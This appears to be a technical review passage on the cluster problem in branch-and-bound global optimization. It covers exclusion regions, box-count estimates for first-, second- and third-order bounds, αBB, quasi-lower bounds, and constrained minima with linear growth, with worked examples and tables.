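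If the deleted box is too small, the search has to cover its sides with small boxes. Kearfott calculates that, in ten dimensions, covering one side of a box 32 times as wide as its neighbors would take 32⁹ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹³ small boxes.

### Exclusion regions

Schichl and Neumaier looked for the largest R that one can prove. They start with a system F(x) = 0, an approximate solution z, and a matrix C that approximates the inverse of the Jacobian at z. The simplest version of their result, which Schichl and colleagues state in the later paper on optimization, needs three numbers:

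- a is at least the length of C·F(z), which is roughly the distance from z to the solution;
- b is at least the size of C·F′(z) − I, the error in the approximate inverse;
- s is at least the size of the second-order terms of C·F in the region.

Suppose x is a solution at distance r from z. Expanding C·F(x) = 0 around z gives

r ≤ a + b·r + s·r².

This inequality fails for every r strictly between the two roots of s·r² − (1 − b)·r + a = 0, so no solution lies at any of those distances. For the same r, the map from x to x − C·F(x) sends the ball of radius r into itself, so the ball contains a solution. The smaller root is the radius of the inclusion region, which contains at least one solution, and the larger root is the radius of the exclusion region, whose interior contains no solutions outside the inclusion region. If z is accurate to many digits, a and b are close to 0, and the two radii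 are about a and 1/s. The search can then delete everything between these radii. Because the inclusion region is so small, a separate test can easily show that it contains only one solution.

For the equations x₁² + x₂² = 25 and x₁x₂ = 12, this gives an exclusion box of [2, 4] × [3, 5] around the solution (3, 4). Another solution, (4, 3), lies on a corner of the box, so any larger square centered at (3, 4) would contain it in its interior. For a second pair of quadratic equations, Schichl and Neumaier obtain a radius of 1, while the older tests they compare give radii between 1/24 and 1/9.5.

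Their last example has n equations in n unknowns, whose solutions are the numbers from 1 to n in any order. The nearest solutions differ by 1 in two coordinates, so the ideal radius is 1 for every n.

| n | Radius, Schichl and Neumaier | Radius, best older test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.021 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| 12 | 0.000092 | 0.00000002 |
| 16 | 0.0000017 | 0.00000000002 |

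At n = 16, the new radius is 85,000 times the old one but still only about a millionth of the ideal. The Jacobian in this example gets much closer to singular as n grows, so the example is unusually hard.

For a problem with n unknowns, the method stores n³ numbers for each solution, or a billion when n is 1,000. Checking another box against them takes on the order of n³ operations. Schichl and Neumaier also describe a version that uses flat-faced regions other than boxes, which needs only about n² numbers and about n² operations per check.

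Schichl and colleagues extended the method to optimization by applying it to the equations for a critical point, which in the unconstrained case set the gradient to zero. The second-order terms of the gradient involve third derivatives of f, so f must have three continuous derivatives. Computing a region takes on the order of n² evaluations of f and n³ further operations.

One of their examples is ⅓x₁³ + x₁x₂² − 25x₁ − 24x₂, which has a local minimizer at (4, 3). The exclusion box is [3, 5] × [2, 4]. It stops at the saddle point (3, 4), which is one of its corners, because the method excludes all other critical points, not just minimizers. Back-boxing could delete much less, because the function is strictly convex only where x₁ > |x₂|, so a square centered at (4, 3) must have a radius below ½.

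Another example estimates three parameters, each between 0.01 and 1, from 15 data points. Back-boxing with the interval Newton test found no pair of exclusion and inclusion boxes, whereas the new method produced an exclusion box 0.00023 wide and an inclusion box 0.000019 wide. Schichl and colleagues cite this example to argue that a large enough exclusion box can make an intractable problem tractable. They do not report how many boxes the search processed with and without the deletion, so the example does not show how much time the deletion saves.

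### Minimizers on a corner

A minimizer can also lie exactly on a corner where 2ⁿ boxes meet. This happens easily, for example when the search region is symmetric around the minimizer, because the first cut in each dimension then goes through it. The 2ⁿ boxes around the corner (1,024 in ten dimensions) survive at every width, however tight the bounds are.

The interval Newton test does not help if the search applies it to these boxes one at a time. For (x − 1)² on [1, 1 + h], N(X) is the single point 1, at the edge of the box. Rounding widens the computed interval slightly past that edge, so the test neither confirms nor discards the box.

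One remedy is to build a new box centered on the minimizer that reaches into all 2ⁿ neighbors, run the test on it, and delete it from each of them. Epsilon-inflation and back-boxing do this, which is why Wechsung and colleagues mention them as ways to avoid the problem. Their own box count assumes that the minimizer is at the center of a box. Another remedy is to shift the cuts, for instance by splitting a side at 45% of its length instead of at the midpoint. The minimizer has to end up well inside a box, because with inexact bounds the neighboring boxes can survive when it is close to the border. *Abstract generalized bisection and a cost bound* (Kearfott, 1987) already included a method for handling solutions on the boundaries between boxes.

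### Where deletion fails

**Singular Hessians.** The second derivative of x⁴ is 12x², so F″(X) contains 0 for every box X around the minimizer, and the test cannot succeed at any width. Schichl and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no technique was known to remove the cluster effect in the singular case, as Schichl and Neumaier had said ten years earlier. Solvers can still limit the work by keeping one larger box around the suspected minimizer, without proving that the box contains one. GlobSol does this, with a width proportional to √h. Kearfott explains that its final list of boxes is certain to contain every global minimizer, but an individual box may contain none.

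Uniqueness tests fail when the minimizers form a continuous set. Kearfott's example is (x₂ − x₁²)², which is 0 along a parabola, so every box around a point on the parabola contains other minimizers. On [−1, 1] × [0, 1], the parabola crosses 2/h columns of boxes of width h, so at least 2,000 boxes survive at h = 0.001 even with exact bounds. A first-order bound leaves a strip about √h wide around the parabola, and the number of surviving boxes grows like h^(−3/2).

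**Active constraints.** A minimizer on the edge of the search region need not be a critical point. For the parabola on [1.01, 5], f′ has no zero for the interval Newton test to confirm. When the constraints only limit the range of each variable, *An Interval Branch and Bound Algorithm for Bound Constrained Optimization Problems* (Kearfott, 1991) treats each face of the region as a separate search region and uses only the derivatives along that face.

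General constraints are harder because the solver has to work with a larger system that includes a multiplier for each constraint, and this system is often singular. Writing an equality constraint as a pair of inequalities is enough to make it singular, so the COCONUT software of Schichl and colleagues detects such pairs and turns them back into equalities. Kearfott notes that practical problems often have more active constraints than variables. His 2014 method does not require uniqueness. It looks for a combination of the constraints that cannot be zero in a thin layer next to the deleted box, so that no point in the layer is feasible. In 14 of 26 test problems, it cleared the layer on at least one side of the box, but it never cleared the layer on all sides.

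**Functions without usable second derivatives.** A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of its input region, so its Hessian is zero inside each piece and does not exist on the borders where the slope changes. If the gradient is zero anywhere inside a piece, it is zero on the whole piece, and the critical point is not unique. Otherwise the minimum lies on a border or at the edge of the input region, where the test has no zero of the gradient to find. A verifier can still skip a region chosen by hand, as programs that check neural controllers do around an equilibrium, but the points inside then need a separate argument.

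## Why second-order bounds can still be expensive, 2004 to 2026

With a second-order bound, the number of boxes clustered around a smooth minimum stops growing as the boxes shrink, but by then there may be too many to process. If an exclusion region cannot remove them, the amount of computation depends on the prefactor K and the dimension n.

### Comparing volumes

In a 2004 survey of global optimization methods, Neumaier estimated the size of the pile by dividing one volume by another. When the search stops at a tolerance ε, the box that contains the minimizer x\* has a width of h = (ε/K)^(1/β) in the worst case. Any other box of this width may survive if f comes within ε of its minimum somewhere in the box. When the Hessian at x\* is positive definite, the points where f is this low fill an ellipsoid of volume v_n·√((2ε)ⁿ/D). Here D is the determinant of the Hessian, and v_n is the volume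 of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Dividing by the volume of a box gives the estimate, which Wechsung and colleagues write in the form

N ≈ v_n · K^(n/β) · √(2ⁿ/D) · ε^(n(1/2 − 1/β)).

The exponent of ε comes from the general growth rule with γ = 2. The tolerance ε is a fairer basis than the width h for comparing bounds of different orders, because a higher-order search can stop at wider boxes. With K = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, a second-order search has to reach a width of 10⁻³, while a third-order search only has to reach 10⁻². In ten dimensions, making ε a million times smaller leaves the pile unchanged at second order, but at third order it shrinks the pile by a factor of 10¹⁰, or until only the boxes touching x\* remain. K also matters less at higher orders. In ten dimensions, doubling it multiplies the estimate by 1,024 at first order, 32 at second order and about 10 at third order.

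Neumaier's determinant-based estimate improves on Du and Kearfott's count, which uses the smallest eigenvalue λ in every direction. If nine of ten eigenvalues are 100λ and the tenth is λ, his estimate is a billion times smaller than if all ten were λ.

If all eigenvalues equal λ and β = 2, the estimate becomes v_n·(2K/λ)^(n/2). According to Kannan and Barton, Neumaier concluded that even a second-order bound might leave exponentially many boxes in the worst case. Wechsung and colleagues objected that v_n goes to zero as n grows, so the estimated cluster eventually disappears. For K = 2.5λ, the formula gives about 8,000 boxes in ten dimensions, 670,000 in 30 dimensions, and less than one in 80 dimensions. At least one box always contains x\*, so the formula must be wrong in 80 dimensions.

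It fails because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ellipsoid lies close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, f is within 0.9ε of its minimum on only about 0.5% of the ellipsoid's volume. A box can therefore survive because it touches the ellipsoid, even though it contains almost none of the ellipsoid's volume.

### Counting the boxes a ball touches

Wechsung and colleagues counted the boxes directly. They enclosed the ellipsoid in a ball of radius r = √(2ε/λ) and assumed x\* is at the center of a box of width h. For β = 2, the ratio r/h is √(2K/λ), which does not depend on ε.

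If r is at most h/2, which happens when K ≤ λ/8, the ball fits inside the central box and no other box survives. A larger ball first enters the boxes that share a face with the central box, then those that share only an edge or corner. A neighbor that is one step away in each of i coordinates is h√i/2 from x\* at its nearest point, so the ball enters it only if K > iλ/8. There are 2ⁱ·C(n, i) such neighbors, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n coordinates. Adding these counts gives the first four rows below.

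| Prefactor K | Limit on the number of boxes | n = 10 | Volume estimate, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to λ/8 | 1 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| up to λ/4 | 1 + 2n | 21 | 0.08 |
| up to 3λ/8 | 1 + 2n² | 201 | 0.6 |
| up to λ/2 | 1 + 8n/3 − 2n² + 4n³/3 | 1,161 | 2.6 |
| 2.5λ | exponential formula | 6,291,456 | 7,969 |

The volume estimates use the largest K in each row. In the fourth row, Wechsung and colleagues print −3n² instead of −2n², which appears to be an error because their general formula gives −2n². The printed version would allow 1,061 boxes in ten dimensions.

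Their stepwise formulas stop at K = 9λ/4, or at nλ/8 if that is smaller. Beyond this point they use

⌈2√(K/λ)⌉^(n−1) · (⌈2√(K/λ)⌉ + 2n·⌈(√2 − 1)√(K/λ)⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For K = 2.5λ and n = 10 this is 4⁹ · 24, or about 6.3 million. It is only an upper limit. In a regular grid centered on x\*, the ball touches exactly 475,929 boxes, about a thirteenth as many.

Wechsung and colleagues conclude that second-order bounds behave in fundamentally different ways depending on K, and that the number of boxes grows exponentially in n when K is above 9λ/4. The behavior does depend on K, but the sudden change at 9λ/4 comes from the formula. The ball touches only boxes that are off center in at most 8K/λ coordinates, so for a fixed K/λ the count grows like a power of n. For K = 2.5λ that power is 20, and the count is still very large. Up to n = 20, the ball touches every box in the central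 block of 3ⁿ boxes, which is about 3.5 billion boxes at n = 20.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that x\* is at the center of a box. If it is not, Wechsung and colleagues replace h with twice the distance from x\* to the nearest side, which can be much smaller. Bisection does not center boxes on minimizers, so a better guide is the average count over all positions of the grid. A box touches the ball if the box's center is inside the ball after widening the ball by half a box in every coordinate direction. The average number of surviving boxes is therefore the volume of this widened ball divided by hⁿ, which is the sum of

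C(n, i) · v_i · (r/h)ⁱ

over i from 0 to n, with v₀ = 1. Neumaier's estimate is the last term of this sum. In ten dimensions the whole sum is 238 boxes at K = λ/8, where a centered minimizer leaves one. At λ/2 it is 4,898, and at 2.5λ it is about 569,000. A prefactor below λ/8 therefore does not eliminate the cluster unless the search also builds a box around the minimizer, as back-boxing and epsilon-inflation do.

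These counts, like Du and Kearfott's, are calculated as if f were equally flat in all directions, so they can be much too high. If nine of the ten eigenvalues are 100λ and K = 2.5λ, the ellipsoid is narrower than a box in those nine directions and touches only 5 boxes in the centered grid, while the exponential formula gives an upper bound of 6.3 million.

### The prefactor of αBB

To find out whether a real method can meet these thresholds, Wechsung and colleagues estimated K for αBB. This widely used method makes f convex by adding a quadratic term, then minimizes the result over the box. On a box with sides [a_i, b_i] the convex function is

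f(x) + Σ α_i (a_i − x_i)(b_i − x_i).

Each product is zero at the ends of its interval and negative in between, so the convex function never exceeds f. Its Hessian is the Hessian of f with 2α_i added to the i-th diagonal entry. The function is sure to be convex if every α_i is half the size of the most negative eigenvalue of f's Hessian on the box.

The product for coordinate i is lowest at the middle of the interval, where it equals −(b_i − a_i)²/4. The convex function is therefore at most Σ α_i (b_i − a_i)²/4 below f at any point of the box. If α is the largest α_i and h is the width of the box, this gap is at most αn·h²/4. So αBB is second order, and K is at most αn/4.

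Substituting this into the thresholds shows that α ≤ λ/(2n) guarantees a single box, and that K stays below 9λ/4 if α ≤ 9λ/n. Both conditions get stricter as n grows. They are also hard to guarantee in advance, because α depends on the worst negative curvature anywhere in the region, while λ depends only on the curvature at the minimizer.

For x⁴ − 4x² on [−1, 4], the second derivative has a minimum of −8 at x = 0, so α = 4 and K is at most 1. The second derivative at the minimizer √2 is λ = 16, so K is at most λ/16, well below the first threshold. Summing ten copies of this function, one per variable, leaves α and λ unchanged but raises the upper bound on K to 10, or 5λ/8. The number of boxes for a centered minimizer then rises from 1 to 4,521.

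This calculation uses one α for the whole region, which is too pessimistic for a solver that recomputes α on each box. Near a minimizer with a positive definite Hessian, f is already convex, so α can be 0 and the lower bound exact. In the example, this holds on every box where all variables exceed about 0.82. The pile of boxes near the minimizer then disappears, and the remaining work is in the boxes farther out, each of which requires αBB to solve a convex optimization problem. Puranik and Sahinidis list many other efforts to tighten such convex bounds, which they describe as a way to mitigate the cluster effect.

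### Boxes left and boxes visited

The counts so far include only the boxes that remain at the final width, but the search also has to process the wider boxes it split to reach them. With a first-order bound, the number of boxes grows so fast as they shrink that the last few rounds of splitting account for most of the total. With a second-order bound, roughly the same number survive each time the width halves, so the total grows like log(1/ε) times that number.

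In the ten-dimensional example with K = 2.5λ, reducing ε by a factor of a million makes the final boxes a thousand times narrower. This takes about ten halvings, and 475,929 boxes remain after each one, so the search must visit nearly five million more boxes at a minimum. A third-order bound leaves fewer boxes as ε shrinks, but Wechsung and colleagues caution that the total may not fall, because the search must still go through the wider boxes first.

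*Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (Dym, 2020) compared a first-order method with αBB and Dym's methods on the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered with regularly spaced local minima. In two variables, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the first-order method visited more and more boxes as the search went deeper and had not finished after ten minutes. αBB and Dym's methods did most of their work on large boxes, before the bounds became tight enough to be useful.

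### Bounds that need to hold on only one box

Dym's methods use a weaker kind of bound, the quasi-lower bound, which can take much less computation. It has to be a valid lower bound only on boxes that contain a global minimizer, because those are the only boxes the midpoint test has to keep. On other boxes it can be too high. If it exceeds the best value found, the box cannot contain a global minimizer, because the bound on a box that does is at most the true minimum.

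The simplest version, qBnB(2), uses a constant L₂ that limits how fast the gradient can change. For a smooth function, L₂ can be the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian anywhere in the region. The gradient is zero at an interior minimizer, so f rises by at most ½L₂d² within a distance d of it. If r is half the diagonal of the box, the center c is at most r from every point in the box. On a box that contains a global minimizer, the minimum of f is therefore at least

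f(c) − ½L₂r².

The quasi-lower bound takes one evaluation of f and no derivatives. For x⁴ − 4x² on [−1, 4], L₂ is 184. On the box [3, 4], f(c) is about 101 and the quasi-lower bound is about 78. The minimum of f on the box is 45, so 78 is not a lower bound. Discarding the box is still correct, because 78 is far above the best value and the box contains no global minimizer.

The bound is second order, with K = nL₂/8 because r = h√n/2. Since L₂ is at least λ, K is at least nλ/8, so above one dimension it cannot be below the single-box threshold. Even for a perfectly round quadratic with L₂ = λ, the test leaves every box whose center is within r of x\*. It depends only on the box's center, so the volume estimate gives the correct average number of remaining boxes. That average is 249 in ten dimensions and roughly doubles with each added dimension. If L₂ is 100λ because f curves more sharply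 somewhere else, the ten-dimensional average is ten billion times larger.

In two dimensions the loss is modest. Dym's L₂ for the six-hump camel back function is 949, while the smallest eigenvalue at each global minimizer is about 7.7. Comparing areas predicts about 130 surviving boxes per minimizer, while Du and Kearfott's runs with the mean value form left about 14. Each box needs only one function value, and qBnB(2) solved the problem in 0.3 seconds.

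If the minimizer is on the edge of the search region, the gradient there may not be zero, so qBnB(2) can discard the box that contains it. Dym's constrained version moves the sample point from the center of the box to the edge of the region whenever the box touches it. The slope at the minimizer along the line from the sample point is then zero. On ten random three-variable problems whose minimizers tended to be on the edge, this version needed about 1,300 iterations on average, compared with 9,900 for a standard second-order method that computes gradients. The unmodified qBnB(2) missed the best value by 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ on average, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

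The idea also works for some functions with kinks. Dym and Shahar Kovalsky first used it to align sets of points, where f(x) is the smallest value of E(x, y) over all y and E is smooth in x. The best y may change with x, so f need not be smooth. The bound still holds because, with y fixed at its best value for x\*, E is a smooth function of x with its minimum at x\*.

### Third-order bounds

Dym's qBnB(3) also uses the fact that the Hessian at a minimizer has no negative eigenvalues. It needs a constant L₃ that limits how fast the Hessian can change, and it handles each box as follows:

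1. Compute the Hessian at the center. If its smallest eigenvalue is below −L₃r, discard the box, because the eigenvalue cannot rise to zero anywhere inside.
2. Otherwise, add just enough of a quadratic centered on c to make f strictly convex near the box.
3. Minimize the new function with Newton's method, starting from the center. If the steps go farther than they could if the box contained a minimizer, discard the box.
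4. Subtract the largest value that the added quadratic can have on the box from the minimum just found. The result is the quasi-lower bound.

The gap is at most 3L₃r³. Near a minimizer with a positive definite Hessian, small enough boxes need no added quadratic and the bound is exact, as with αBB. Each box requires computing a Hessian and taking a few Newton steps. qBnB(2) gives better bounds for large boxes, so the combined method qBnB(2+3) switches to the third-order bound only once r is below L₂/(6L₃).

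Dym compared the methods on nine standard test functions with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and a time limit of one hour.

| Function | n | qBnB(2) | qBnB(2+3) | αBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 8 s |
| Camel back | 2 | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 12 s |
| Goldstein–Price | 2 | 2,608 s | 82 s | 2,659 s |
| Shubert | 2 | 1 s | 0.8 s | 415 s |
| Hartman | 3 | 172 s | 118 s | unsolved |
| Three Shekel functions | 4 | unsolved | unsolved | unsolved |
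| Hartman | 6 | unsolved | unsolved | unsolved |

Third order helped a lot on only one function, Goldstein–Price, where the switch comes at r ≈ 0.1. For the three-variable Hartman function, it comes at r ≈ 0.003. Some of the advantage over αBB comes from the software, because αBB used a general-purpose Matlab solver for its convex problems. Dym also used a single L₂ and L₃ for the whole region, which makes the prefactors larger than necessary. None of the methods solved a problem with more than three variables within an hour, although all are at least second order.

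*A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization* (Kumar and Bajaj, 2026) proposes a third-order bound meant to hold on every box. It expands f to second order around the midpoint and subtracts (Θ/6)·d³, where d is the distance from the midpoint and Θ is at least L₃. By Taylor's theorem, the result never exceeds f. The gap is at most (L₃ + Θ)·ω³/48, where ω is the length of the box's diagonal, so the bound is third order as long as Θ stays fixed.

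Minimizing a cubic over a box is hard in general. If the cubic is concave along each coordinate, its minimum is at a corner, so evaluating all 2ⁿ corners finds it. Kumar and Bajaj make the cubic concave in this way by raising Θ to at least 0.6·a/ω, where a is the largest diagonal entry of the Hessian at the midpoint. Checking the corners takes 1,024 evaluations in ten dimensions and about a million in 20, the size of their largest problems. Each box also needs a Hessian and bounds on the third derivatives.

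Near a smooth minimum a is positive, so Θ grows like 1/ω as the boxes shrink, and the limit on the gap is about aω²/80, which is only second order. The condition also fails to make the cubic concave, because the second derivatives of d³ are zero at the midpoint and no value of Θ can cancel a positive second derivative of f there. For f(x) = x²/2 on [−h/2, h/2], the rule gives Θ = 0.6/h. At both corners the cubic is h²/8 − h²/80 = 9h²/80, but the true minimum of f is 0. The computed lower bound is therefore too high, and the search may discard the box that contains the minimizer. The same failure can occur on any small box around a minimizer with a positive definite Hessian.

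Kumar and Bajaj report that their method solved 87% of 130 test problems to a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ within 1,000 iterations. αBB solved 81%, and an older second-order method that also evaluates corners solved 73%. Within 1,000 seconds, the three methods solved 81%, 76% and 59%. A search that wrongly discards boxes finishes sooner, so these results may overstate the gain. The program also runs a local solver on every box it creates, so it may often return the correct minimum without proving it correct.

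## Constraints and minima with linear growth, 2014 to 2018

The second-order counts above assume a smooth minimum inside the search region. Many practical problems have constraints, which often place the minimum at a point where the function still has a slope, as the end of the interval did for the parabola on [1.01, 5]. The function may then rise steeply in every direction the constraints allow, so even a first-order bound can be enough to discard the boxes around the minimizer.

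Kannan and Barton showed in 2017 that some constrained problems can avoid the cluster problem without second-order convergence. Short statements of the theory usually leave this case out. Dym writes that first-order methods will in general run into the cluster problem, and Puranik and Sahinidis conclude from the earlier analyses that overcoming it takes at least second-order convergence.

### Two ways to discard a box

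Solving a constrained problem means finding the lowest value of f among the feasible points, those that satisfy every constraint. Kannan and Barton study solvers that replace f and the constraints on each box with simpler convex versions, called relaxations. The relaxed problem allows every feasible point in the box and possibly some others, and its objective is never above f, so its minimum is a lower bound on f over the feasible points in the box.

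The solver can discard a box if this lower bound comes within ε of the best value found, or if the relaxed constraints have no solution in the box, which proves that it contains no feasible point. Convergence order has to be defined separately for each test.

For a box that contains a feasible point, the bounding gap is the lowest value of f over the box's feasible points minus the computed lower bound. This gap includes the error from relaxing the constraints, because the relaxed problem may allow an infeasible point with a lower value of f.

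At an infeasible point, the relevant quantity is the constraint violation, the distance from the constraint values in the box to the nearest permitted values. The relaxed constraints underestimate this violation, and the order is β if the error is at most K·h^β. If the true violation is more than v everywhere in a box, the solver can discard the box once K·h^β falls to v.

### Where the boxes collect

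Kannan and Barton divide the search region into five parts. Their analysis uses two tolerances that the solver does not, ε_f for the violation and ε_o for the objective. They choose both so that the same box width, δ = (ε/K)^(1/β), works for every part that is easy to clear. β and K describe the bounds at feasible points.

| Part | Constraint violation | Value of f | When a box inside it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
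| Clearly infeasible | above ε_f | any | by width δ, through the constraints |
| Nearly feasible, high value | at most ε_f | more than ε_o above the minimum | by width δ, through the lower bound |
| Nearly feasible, low value | at most ε_f | at most ε_o above the minimum | possibly much later |
| Feasible, high value | none | more than ε above the minimum | before width δ, through the lower bound |
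| Nearly optimal | none | at most ε above the minimum | at width δ, through the lower bound |

Boxes collect in two of these parts. The algorithm may have to cover the nearly optimal part completely with boxes of width δ, because f is too close to its minimum there for it to discard wider ones. The number of boxes is roughly the number of cubes of width δ that the part touches.

Nearly feasible points with a low value of f are harder to discard. Just outside the feasible set, f can be lower than the constrained minimum, and then no lower bound on f can remove a box containing such points. Only the constraints can remove it, and their violation is almost zero close to the minimizer x\*. Kannan and Barton therefore assume that x\* is at the center of a box of width δ. The solver discards that box by its lower bound, which also removes the infeasible points nearest to x\*.

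In their Example 4, the solver minimizes x over −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, subject to x² ≤ 0, x ≤ 1 and x ≥ −1. Only x = 0 satisfies the first constraint, so the minimum is 0. The objective can be bounded exactly. For x², they use a first-order lower bound, the true minimum over the box minus the width of the box.

Box k to the left of 0, counting outward from k = 0, is [−(k + 1)h, −kh]. The smallest value of x² on this box is k²h², and the computed bound is k²h² − h. The constraint removes the box only if this bound is positive, so the box survives if k²h ≤ 1. If ε is smaller than h, this leaves 11 boxes at h = 0.01, 101 at h = 0.0001 and 1,001 at h = 0.000001. To the right of 0 the objective is positive, so the lower bound removes every box.

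The cluster of boxes looks like half of the one around the parabola (x − 1)², but it takes more work to clear. The lower bound removes only boxes within ε of 0. Just beyond that distance, the constraint violation is about ε², so the boxes there must be about ε² wide, which is a millionth for ε = 0.001. Even a search that could choose every width freely would need about 1/ε boxes, or 1,000, between −1 and −ε. Around a smooth unconstrained minimum in one variable, the number of boxes grows only like 1/√ε.

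A second-order bound on the constraint prevents the cluster. If the solver subtracts h² instead of h, the condition becomes k² ≤ 1, and two boxes survive at every width.

For n variables and constraints of this kind, Kannan and Barton get a worst-case count for first-order bounds that grows like ε_f^(−1.5n), compared with ε_f^(−0.5n) on the nearly optimal part. They suspect that their counting method inflates the first exponent, because it covers points that the lower bound would remove. Example 4 supports this, since its exponent is −1 rather than −1.5, though that is still worse than −0.5.

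### When first-order bounds are enough

Kannan and Barton's main result concerns L, the smallest slope of f at x\* in any direction that leads to nearby feasible points. The slope is measured per unit of distance, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. If L is positive, then at feasible points in some neighborhood of x\*, f rises by at least L/2 times the distance from x\*. The factor of ½ allows for curvature.

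The nearly optimal points are then at most 2ε/L from x\*. With a first-order bound, the boxes there have width ε/K. Both lengths are proportional to ε, so the number of boxes depends on K/L and not on ε. If K is at most L/4 and x\* is at the center of a box, that box covers all of these points. At most 1 + 2n boxes are needed for K up to L/2, and at most 1 + 2n² for K up to 3L/4.

At an unconstrained minimum of a smooth function, the gradient is zero, so L is zero and the result does not apply. Constraints can make L positive by ruling out the directions in which f is flat or falling.

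In a two-variable example from the same paper, the objective is −x₁ − x₂ and the feasible set lies below two curved constraints that cross at x\* ≈ (2.33, 3.18). Along one of the curves, x₂ falls by 4.7 for each unit that x₁ rises, so the objective rises by 3.7 over a 1-norm distance of 5.7, a slope of 0.649. The objective rises more steeply in every other feasible direction, so L is 0.649.

A similar condition applies to the nearly feasible points. In every infeasible direction from x\*, either f or the constraint violation has to rise linearly. In the example, the objective falls straight up from the corner, but the violation rises by 1 per unit of distance. In the infeasible directions where the violation rises more slowly, the objective has a slope of at least 0.298. First-order bounds with a small enough prefactor therefore suffice everywhere around this minimizer.

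The theory had some experimental support by then. Kannan and Barton note that Goldsztejn, Domes and Chevalier had observed the same scaling in a 2014 study of problems with several objectives.

### A corner of the unit cube

The number of boxes can stop growing and still be very large. For example, the sum x₁ + … + xₙ, with every variable between 0 and 1, has its minimum of 0 at the origin. The limits on the variables act as the constraints. Suppose that the bounding gap is exactly K·h on every box of width h and that the search has already found the value 0.

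Take the box that starts kᵢ steps from the origin in each coordinate i. The true minimum on it is (k₁ + … + kₙ)h, so its lower bound is

(k₁ + … + kₙ − K)h.

The midpoint test discards the box if this is positive. The box survives if k₁ + … + kₙ is at most K, a condition that does not depend on h. For a whole number K, there are C(K + n, n) ways to choose the steps if the grid has at least K + 1 boxes along each side.

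| n | K | Surviving boxes at every width | Kannan and Barton's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 33 |
| 10 | 3 | 286 | 846,369 |
| 10 | 10 | 184,756 | 110 billion |

The last column uses the version of their limit for convex objectives, which does not need the factor of ½. With L = 1 and the values of K in the table, this limit is K^(n−1)·(K + 2n⌈K/2⌉). It is so high mainly because it covers a region that extends in every direction from the origin, although only one of the 2ⁿ corners around the origin lies in the cube.

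The number of surviving boxes rises steeply with K. Half of the 184,756 boxes have a lower bound of exactly 0, so a gap slightly below 10h would leave 92,378. Halving every slope of the objective has the same effect as doubling K and raises the count from 184,756 to about 30 million.

How fast the number of boxes grows with the dimension n depends on whether K also grows. For K = 3 the count is roughly n³/6, and at n = 100 it is 176,851. But errors in a bound often add up over the variables. If a program computes each xᵢ as 2xᵢ − xᵢ, interval arithmetic makes the lower bound too low by h for each variable, so K equals n. The count is then C(2n, n), which nearly quadruples with each added dimension and reaches about 138 billion at n = 20.

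As with second-order bounds at a smooth minimum, a smaller tolerance only adds more rounds of halving. Reducing ε by a factor of a million takes about 20 more rounds here, which for n = 10 and K = 10 adds about 3.7 million surviving boxes to the total. A second-order bound with the same prefactor would do much better, because with a gap of K·h² only the box at the origin survives once h is below 1/K.

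### Minima with a kink

Even without constraints, a function rises linearly from a sharp minimum, as |x₁| + |x₂| does from the origin. Kannan and Barton report that *Global optimization in reduced space*, Wechsung's 2014 MIT doctoral thesis, showed that first-order bounds may be enough for an unconstrained minimum where the function is not differentiable. They extended this to constrained problems, where L is the smallest directional derivative at x\* over the feasible directions and the limit on the number of boxes has the same form. ReLU networks have kinks of this sort.

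For |x₁| + … + |xₙ|, each of the 2ⁿ corners around the origin behaves like the corner of the cube. If the cuts pass through the origin and the gap is K·h, the number of surviving boxes is 2ⁿ·C(K + n, n). For n = 10 and K = 10, about 189 million boxes survive at every width.

A kink at the minimum keeps the cluster from growing only if the function rises linearly in every direction. The function |x₁| + x₂² has a kink at the origin, but its slope there along the x₂ axis is zero. With a first-order bound, the number of boxes in its cluster grows like h^(−1/2), the same rate as for a parabola in one variable.

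### When second-order bounds are needed

Equality constraints usually make L zero. If all the functions are smooth, no inequality holds with equality at x\*, and x\* satisfies the Lagrange multiplier condition, then the gradient of f at x\* is a linear combination of the gradients of the equality constraints. Any direction along the feasible surface is perpendicular to these gradients, so f has zero slope in that direction. Kannan and Barton conclude that such problems need at least second-order bounds, provided that x\* is not an isolated feasible point.

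Inequalities can have the same effect if the edge of the feasible set is tangent to a level set of f. One of their examples minimizes x₂ subject to x₂ ≥ x₁². The objective is linear with a nonzero gradient, but along the edge of the feasible set it grows only as the square of x₁.

If the bounding gap is K·h and the constraint bounds are exact, boxes survive up to a height of about K·h and out to √(K·h) on either side. They form a strip about 2√(K/h) columns wide and at most about K + 1 boxes tall, so their number grows like h^(−1/2). Around a smooth unconstrained minimum in two variables, it would grow like 1/h, because the cluster would be wide in both directions.

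Second-order bounds remove the dependence on ε if f rises at least quadratically over the feasible points near x\*. The exact condition is that some c > 0 satisfies

∇f(x\*)ᵀd + ½dᵀ∇²f(x\*)d ≥ c‖d‖²

for every step d from x\* to a nearby feasible point, where ‖d‖ is the ordinary length of the step. The nearly optimal points then lie within √(2ε/c) of x\*, and the boxes there have width √(ε/K), so ε cancels. Without constraints, c is half the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the result reduces to that of Wechsung and colleagues, with similar thresholds for K. For the nearly feasible points, either f or the violation has to rise at least quadratically in every infeasible direction, and the bounds on both have to be second order.

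Even this condition can fail. If the constraint in the last example is x₂ ≥ x₁⁴, the objective grows only as x₁⁴ along the edge. Kannan and Barton describe a hierarchy in which slower growth calls for higher-order bounds.

Constraints can also reduce the dimension of the cluster. If the solver's equations determine m of the n variables as smooth functions of the others, the nearly optimal points lie on a surface of dimension n − m. The exponent in the box count then drops from n to n − m, though the count also gains a factor that depends on how steep the surface is. If f has a nonzero gradient at x\*, the nearly optimal region is so thin along the gradient that one layer of boxes covers it when ε is small and the bounds have order above 1, so the exponent is n − 1.

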